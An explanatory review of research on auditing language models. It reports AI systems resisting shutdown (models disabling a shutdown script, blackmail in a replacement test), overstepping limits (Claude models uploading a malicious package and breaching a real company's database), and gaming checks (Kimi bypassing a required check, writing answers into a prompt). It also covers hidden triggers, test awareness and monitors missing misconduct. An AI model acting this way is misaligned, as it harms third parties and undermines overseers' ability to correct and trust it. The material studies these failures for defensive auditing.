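A behaviour with a secret trigger is hard to find because the model's outputs and activations may look normal until someone uses the trigger. Comparing weights may avoid this problem. In the second part of their neuron study, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They did this for models with secret triggers, models in which narrow training had caused wider misbehaviour, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

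Researchers identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that find a behaviour from the weights. They also report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They can use neurons to intervene on a model as well as to read it, by steering with the direction that a neuron adds to the activations. This worked about as well as steering with trained directions. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

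Shone and Dunlap applied the same approach to models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. An auditor who relied on the models' answers would have concluded that it was gone.

### Were the planted behaviours too easy to read?

The main objection to all these games is that planting a behaviour may leave unusually obvious traces. In 2025 Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The agent identified the subject much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the finding as evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of what the model represents. An undesired goal in a frontier model might instead develop gradually from many kinds of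 data, none of which states it. A catalogue could therefore do well in every game and still miss such a goal.

The games themselves provide a good deal of support for this objection. Marks and colleagues stated the model's objective outright in its training documents, and trained the model on them in a separate final stage instead of mixing them into its original training. Both choices probably made the objective easier to find. The two features they found at the start of the assistant's turn were active in over 90% of ordinary conversations, whatever the subject. This could mean that the model considered its reward model in nearly every conversation, but a trace left by narrow training would look the same.

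AuditBench supports part of the objection too. White-box tools helped only on models trained on documents after supervised fine-tuning. But the black-box tool that continues plain text benefited far more from document training than any white-box tool did. Explicit training text seems to make a model easier to audit by almost any method, so the games overstate how well other tools work, not just catalogues of representations.

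A catalogue of features may still miss such traces. The AuditBench models trained on conversations had also learned one narrow behaviour each, yet sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little help. Minder and colleagues had compared two versions of a model, as Shone and Dunlap later did with neurons, whereas the AuditBench tools examined only the finished one. The AuditBench autoencoders had also been publicly released earlier for the original Llama model, so they may have had no feature for what the new training added. Bricken and colleagues saw the same weakness when their autoencoder had not been trained on the relevant documents. Autoencoders trained on the modified models might have done better.

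The artificial training could also make the games too hard in one respect, because nearly all of these models were trained not to confess. A real model with an unwanted habit may never have learned to hide it, and asking it directly might then work better than it does here. But a capable model that hides its goals well would be harder to question than any of the test models, so these results could either understate or overstate how well direct questioning works.

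For catalogues, the objection weakens the successes more than the failures. The NLA result is good evidence that a model's activations can reveal information the auditor was never given, but it comes from one model whose makers had written out its secret for it in detail. Researchers can avoid planted behaviours, as the CHIVE test does, but to judge whether a tool is right they must first establish by experiment what changes the model's behaviour.

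## Can readings of activations predict what would change a model's behaviour?

On the best evidence so far, readings of activations are no better than a careful reading of the conversation at predicting what would change a behaviour that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that had helped auditors in games with planted behaviours. An AI agent had to predict which changes to a prompt would make a model's odd behaviour more or less common, and it did no better with any of the tools than without them.

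### Judging an explanation by the predictions it supports

When a model does something odd in an ordinary conversation, nobody knows the true cause in advance, so researchers have no right answer to compare an explanation with. They can still check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test with two phases:

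ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

x is the original input, y is the model's answer, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. P is a person or another model that predicts the answer to x′. The explanation is useful if P's predictions with it (ŷ₂) match the model's real answers more often than P's predictions without it (ŷ₁). Without the first phase, the explanation could get credit for answers P would have predicted anyway.

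*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's usefulness for prediction from its faithfulness, which is whether the explanation matches the model's actual decision process. An explanation that supports good predictions may meet Woodward's standard but not the stricter one from Machamer and colleagues.

### How CHIVE finds behaviours and their causes

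To get enough test cases, Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
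3. Investigate. An agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
4. Verify. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, from 1 to 10. For the evaluation, the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30.

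Other edits helped narrow down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma got the range wrong 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made little difference (93% wrong), and a comment explaining what the two parameters did only lowered the error rate to 73%. Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggested, although it often traced the arithmetic correctly in the same response.

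The researchers turned experiments like these into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15. They excluded edits in between, partly so that chance variation would not decide the label. By these rules, the claim about renaming the parameters a and b is true, because the rate fell by 83 points. The claim about removing the rest of the script is false, and "upper" and "lower", at about 30 points, would give no usable claim. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing.

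The agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these to be partly wrong. Such errors would not affect the labels, which depend only on how the model answered the edited prompt. The researchers removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results they could not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

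### The transcript alone against three tools

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because editing them would have let it run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

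The table shows the AUROC for three predictors. A score of 0.5 means the predictor is no better than chance at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

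No tool improved any predictor's score, and two considerably lowered Gemini's. The NLA raised Opus's accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%, an overall loss of about two percentage points.

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to make the tools work, but nothing they tried produced any uplift. They varied the number of calls from two to ten and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, and the change in AUROC was always between −0.012 and +0.004. They had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test with a second model, Qwen3-8B, with a version of it that reasons before answering, and with all 4,433 of the original claims about Gemma.

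The scores left room for improvement, but nobody knows how much. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them, so even a perfect reading of the activations might not bring the AUROC close to 1.

### Both ends of the arrow, but not the arrow

The tools' output usually mentioned both the factor that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it lacked the connection between them. The researchers had a judge model check the NLA descriptions for 479 claims whose edit had changed the behaviour. Only three of these claims (0.6%) had a description that explicitly stated that the factor caused the behaviour. Checking the descriptions for every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the predictor had not simply looked in the wrong places.

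Weaker clues were more common. A second judge, which did not know the labels, found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues therefore carried some information, but nearly all of it was already in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions changed the AUROC by 0.001.

The NLA's descriptions also tended to lead the predictor to expect that an edit would make no difference. In one task, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for themselves, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, the predictor had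 noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt and leaned towards the right answer.

In other cases the NLA helped. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The descriptions contained the same phrase at every token of the explanation and didn't mention the surrounding code. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the surrounding code. Across the whole test, the NLA's successes and failures roughly cancelled out.

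This fits the NLA's training objective, since a statement about what an activation will lead to may not help reconstruct that activation. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools could extract the causal information from activations, or whether activations lack it and researchers would need the weights or a circuit.

It also suggests why the same tools did better on planted behaviours. When a model has been trained to exploit reward-model errors, its activations represent that idea even in conversations about recipes, where it stands out because nothing in the prompt refers to it. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was in the prompt, so a description that mentioned it did not look unusual.

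One defence of these tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined this using four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to find the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the cause the NLA had found was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a model can list the likely causes without an NLA, an auditor mostly needs help finding out which one is right.

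### What the result means for claims about a model's beliefs

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues explain why its result may not carry over to system cards. Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, whereas a system card may cover a model that wrote code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviour might have clearer representations. Because of its read-only rule, the study is also not evidence against steering or activation patching.

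Another difference is that system cards often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Such claims remain central to audits. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in the context drove its decisions.

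Karvonen and colleagues note that claims about a model's beliefs often imply a counterfactual. Learning that a model considered a bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the permissions alone. If it would have gone ahead after a clear warning that the bypass was forbidden, the reassurance would be false even if the description of its belief were accurate. Readings are also often taken after the act, when a model may represent that it has deceived someone without ever having intended to. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until tested with an intervention. They add that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tools' findings with what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

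This seems right, but the readings still have some use. An auditor who finds signs of concealment in a model's activations has good reason to investigate, whatever caused the behaviour.

Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, comments on the results in the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He considers the test fair and came away less confident in the tools, but thinks the best case for them is behaviour that is hard to explain by editing prompts. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it has recognised a test, without mentioning this. Making the scenario more realistic would be the obvious experiment, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. By design, CHIVE contains only behaviours that somebody could explain by editing a prompt.

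A reader of the post suggested that many of these behaviours might reflect simple correlations in the training data, which would leave little processing for a tool to detect. The example was a model that had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity, but it chose the show in 30 of 30 responses when the title came first and in only 4 of 30 when it came last. The suggestion is plausible for a case like this, but an auditor can't tell beforehand which behaviours have such simple causes. In the harder cases that Marks describes, nobody could easily notice if the tool was wrong.

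### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Another approach, used by Karvonen and colleagues, is to ask the model itself. They added a yes-or-no question to the end of a model's own conversation, such as whether its description of randomNum would change if the parameters had different names, and trained the model to answer. They used about 37,000 questions for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

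The skill transferred to a kind of question that was not in the training data. Users described a personal dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong, and the researchers asked the model whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of those where it hadn't. Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations, answered yes in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively. The larger trained model still answered yes far too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference. On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models did about as well as Opus.

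Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models' confident claims about the effects of edits were often wrong.

A model that predicts itself well may have privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. Or it may have learned from the examples how it tends to behave. To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about Qwen3-8B, and vice versa. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning made models better at judging whether an edit would change their answer, but not consistently through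 privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own.

Training a model on questions about itself can change its behaviour, so that the training answers no longer accurately describe what it does. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations matched its new behaviour more closely than they matched the answers it was trained on.

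*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant and shares its weights. Across five tests, the observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3, an outside model that read the transcript, and 0.796 for activation oracles. Its advantage was largest on the two tests that asked counterfactual questions. Two other models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that access to the assistant's internals helped. However, GLM-5.3 scored much higher than both without this training, so they may have been poor comparisons.

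In the same study, activation oracles did better than the other methods at predicting the assistant's response from the prompt alone. They answered 71% of questions about the upcoming response correctly, compared with 63% for the observer and about 50% for models that read the prompt as text. The oracle had been trained on similar questions, but its lead suggests that the activations contain information about a response before the model writes it. Predicting the response to the original prompt doesn't require identifying which part of the prompt would have to change to alter that response.

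## What evidence explained the conduct of frontier models?

Investigators of frontier models have no deliberately planted answer to find. In the best-documented cases since 2025, they read a model's activations or written reasoning and also changed its prompts, activations or training. The readings mostly gave them hypotheses, and most of the firm conclusions came from observing the effects of the changes.

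### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its recognition of tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it and found almost no misaligned behaviour. But the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, so its good scores might have depended on that suspicion.

The system card describes how researchers ran snapshots from different stages of training on the same misalignment tests and used sparse autoencoders to find features that had become more active. Several of the features whose activity increased most responded to fake or suspicious content. These findings suggested that training had strengthened the model's recognition of contrived scenarios. They did not show that this recognition improved the model's behaviour, because a model can notice that a scenario is contrived and behave well for other reasons.

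To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers built steering directions from pairs of texts, one implying that the model could distinguish tests from real use and the other implying that it could not. They then subtracted these directions from the model's activations. The most effective direction raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 0% to about 8% in scenarios chosen because they seemed likely to expose misconduct. Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended concept, so the researchers repeated the experiment with random autoencoder features and found that the rate stayed close to zero.

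The 0% score was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave if it suspected nothing. But the 8% is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use either, because the scenarios were unusual and the figure comes from the most effective of several directions. The direction may also represent a more general suspicion of fabricated content. A model without that suspicion would be easier for a real user to deceive, so part of the increase could come from losing a useful skill, and the tests with random features can't rule this out.

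### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. In the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs, which describe activations in words, to look for such cases. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was going to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

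To measure this more systematically, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript's responses. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found signs in any of the 50 descriptions that the model recognized a test. Since nobody can observe what a model believes, they checked the measure by changing things that should make the model more or less suspicious.

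The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. It flagged only two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Next, they steered the model using a direction for evaluation awareness. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting the direction lowered it. Finally, they rewrote prompts to resemble ordinary requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone with a puzzling laboratory result. Across 11 evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

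These checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion. The percentages are less informative because they depend on how many positions are sampled. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would find awareness in about 5% of transcripts where the model suspected nothing, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model expressed in writing, and even descriptions taken right next to a remark expressing suspicion often failed to mention it.

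The three checks tested whether the NLA readings were accurate, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 experiment tested whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether a good score depends on the model suspecting a test needs both kinds of evidence.

### Replies in Russian and a wrong sum

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch, because the NLA descriptions had referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

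The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user's native language as something other than English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

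Here the catalogue listed what the model represented and also pointed to a cause outside the model that the researchers could look for. The edit ruled out a rival explanation. Finding the faulty data makes their account very plausible, but retraining the model without those examples would test directly whether the switching stops.

Another case concerned a possible lie. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this by showing that the earlier answer contributed more than the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had probably noticed the mismatch at that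 point and had not planned to deceive anyone. This conclusion is reasonable, though the descriptions could have missed a plan at the earlier tokens.

Researchers can also use NLA descriptions to construct the intervention. In a small experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction. This is evidence that the model's information about the reward influenced its choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's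 public interface.

### Gemini and the shutdown instruction

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models working through a list of maths problems disabled a script that was about to shut them down. They did so even after being told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this behaviour in Gemini without reading the model's activations. According to the summary of their study in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction. When the researchers clarified in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

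A clearer instruction should solve the problem if Gemini was confused about priorities, but make little difference if it had a strong drive to keep running. The result, which the researchers obtained by editing a prompt, is good evidence against a strong drive in this setting.

This evidence is consistent with a weak preference for continuing that a direct order overrides. It also does not explain the behavior of other models. Palisade Research later reported that some of them, including Grok 4, interfered with a shutdown despite explicit instructions not to.

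### Claude's intrusions into real systems

During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic attributed three of these incidents mainly to operational failures. In their reasoning, the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised this explanation and acknowledged that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

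In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated 72% of its tool results as part of a simulation and clearly recognised only 1% as signs of the real internet. When the researchers showed each result to separate instances of the same model without the rest of the transcript, those instances classified 79% as coming from real systems. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs, but something about its situation during the exercise changed how it interpreted them.

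The researchers also edited the transcript to add signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload, and reran the model from that point. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. A mistaken belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the model's behaviour, since raising doubts about the simulation didn't make it more cautious.

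The same kind of experiment gave different results for the other models:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | No clear change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that a host is on the public internet | Never used the original upload route; 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% of reruns |
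| Internal research model | Real company's name replaced with a fictional one | Backed off in 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its reasoning that the situation is real | Backed off in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the target in 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | Acted against the target in 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target refusing access | Acted against the target in 23%, almost always by only reading data |
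| Claude Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | Acted against the target in 0% |

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. More evidence that the company was real therefore did not change the model's behaviour, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised changed it a great deal. The internal research model was more sensitive to whether the target was real. However, its 100% result came from writing the conclusion into the model's reasoning, so it does not show that the model would have reached that conclusion by itself.

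Another experiment suggested that Mythos 5's own recent actions made it more likely to continue. When the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action. If the model took three more turns first, it stopped in only 40%.

### What the internal readings added

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not expressed. One was the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that normally precede a given word. It detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences that did not. The other was an NLA, whose descriptions suggested that something was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation.

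Both results fit the idea that the model was less certain than it claimed, but they are weak evidence for it. In one example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page from the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real one. The page was real, so the NLA could have been describing its contents and not the model's opinion of them. Interpreting the 19% also requires knowing how often an NLA describes something as "real" when a model is actually in a simulation.

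The NLA also described some of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as attempts to justify continuing, and did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model denied causing harm. Anthropic points out that these answers did contain arguments for continuing, so the NLA may only have been summarising the text. For the internal research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model continued the task. It did not appear reliably in any of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison has the same weakness, because the model needed to argue for continuing only when it continued.

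Anthropic calls the readings inconclusive on their own, and the CHIVE study likewise warns that causal claims from such tools are only suggestive until tested. Without the readings, the transcripts and reruns would still show that Mythos 5 misread its evidence and acted recklessly. They don't settle whether it privately knew better, and neither do the readings. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than reruns or internal readings because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. Yet its July explanation went wrong by relying on written reasoning, and the reruns did much to correct it.

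### Reproducing the incidents and searching for their origin

Anthropic couldn't tell from a handful of incidents how often a model would behave this way, so it built simulated versions in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

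The simulation made these figures hard to interpret. In every harmful run, the model had decided that the environment was fake, or at least that the people in it were. That belief was wrong in the original incidents but correct in the simulation, so the reproduction can't show whether a model reasoned badly or noticed an artificial setting. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates.

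Anthropic then searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild versions, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% towards the end. If training had consistently rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common. The researchers did find computer-use tasks in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. These made up about 0.025% of all training episodes and also became rarer over time.

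A training experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained another version of Mythos 5 from a checkpoint midway through its training, using more exercises that rewarded respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. Biased reasoning was rated from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. So the exercises reduce biased reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show where that reasoning came from.

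### A protocol for telling misalignment from confusion

These investigations share a method that researchers now call model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a bad action as misalignment if the model knew that it violated the user's intent and did it anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it.

The method responds to a weakness in earlier research. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour infer too much from what a model does, partly because they include too few causal interventions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The list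 was compiled to show that such explanations exist, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

In the protocol from *Model Incrimination* (2026), investigators first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, without assuming that the reasoning is honest or complete. They then test each hypothesis, mainly by changing the model's instructions or surroundings. Because nobody knows the correct explanation, they look for several independent experiments that support the same conclusion. The paper applies this protocol in six environments where models behaved in concerning ways.

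One of their subjects was Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had to add an automatic check for a certain type of error to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would take.

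The researchers tested whether this was really an aversion to effort:

1. If the model was avoiding work, it should take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
2. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes advise another person to leave the errors alone. It never did.
3. If it knew that it was acting against the user's wishes, it might try to hide the shortcut. The researchers let it choose between a broad review, which would expose a shortcut, and a narrow one, which would not. It did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing all the errors.

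The first two results support the explanation that the model was avoiding effort. The third is weaker evidence, because the model might have suspected a test, failed to see how the review could expose it, or been unwilling to go as far as a cover-up. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that they could easily be wrong about the second point.

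The result of an intervention can also fit both explanations. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to improve a general prompt for solving maths problems, but it often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it risked doing this. The researchers inferred that it had shown poor judgement rather than cheated on purpose. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it expected somebody to read the notes.

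Several motives may operate at once. *Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya and Gerson, reports an example from a later model, Kimi K2.5. The researchers asked it to improve an email to investors, and it discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the documents lowered the rate to 35%, and the rate approached zero only when the researchers removed several motives together. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made a difference only after they had removed the stronger motives. An investigator who tests factors one at a time could therefore wrongly dismiss some of them.

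The model's explanations were a poor guide to which motive mattered most. Of the many reasons it cited, the ethical one was not the most frequent, even though removing it had the largest effect. The model also disclosed the problem far more often when writing to the company's board (88% of runs) than when writing to a regulator (23%), a difference that is hard to explain by ethical concern alone.

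Later studies have found signs that confusion was not the only cause. *Why do models task game?* examined models that get credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. How often DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. A model that had only misunderstood the task would have no reason to respond to oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute found that such strategic factors influenced models' unsanctioned behaviour about as much as non-strategic ones, such as clearer instructions. It regards earlier one-off incidents as partly indicative of genuine misalignment.

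A model may not fit either category. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a warning from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that one circuit could drive a behaviour while another represents disapproval of it. The question of whether such a model "knew" it was doing wrong may have no clear answer. A comment under *Why did my model do that?* advises against generalising from one model to another, and urges equal caution before concluding that a model was confused or that it was misaligned.

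### Why the cause changes the remedy

Suppose a coding agent deletes the software that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program run faster, a simple filter that asks for approval before any destructive command may be enough. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that an agent that meant to escape oversight will look for a way around the filter, so the developer will need stronger and more expensive protection. A developer who mistakes subversion for confusion will choose a safeguard that the model can defeat. The opposite mistake wastes effort on containment when a clearer instruction would have worked, as it did for Gemini.

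The cause also affects which monitors work. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the researchers showed it only the actions and their results. The written reasoning helped in the case of the internal research model, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not remarked on the harm it had caused.

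The same safeguard had different effects on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the incidents with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The classifier would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions and 66% of Mythos 5's. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action.

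## Does an auditor need a complete account of the mechanism?

An auditor who wants to show that a model has a problem needs only one well-tested finding. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and its misbehaviour increased, they could conclude, without understanding the rest of the model, that its good scores were unreliable. Showing that a model is safe is harder, because a single exception would disprove the claim "nothing in this model will cause serious harm". The auditor would have to know that the search had missed nothing important, and the obvious way to know that is to understand the whole model.

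Some of the most ambitious hopes for interpretability depend on this argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pointed out in 2025 that developers learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works. He suggested that looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) called this view an isolated demand for rigour, because people who hold it recognise that a deceptive model could pass every behavioural test but assume that interpretability has no flaws as serious. Nanda points out that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no known right answers to check them against, and that proving deception is absent is very hard.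 If an auditor finds no mechanism for deception, it is unclear whether they need to have understood 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model for that result to be reassuring. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, added that a new model might deceive people differently from the models researchers had already studied.

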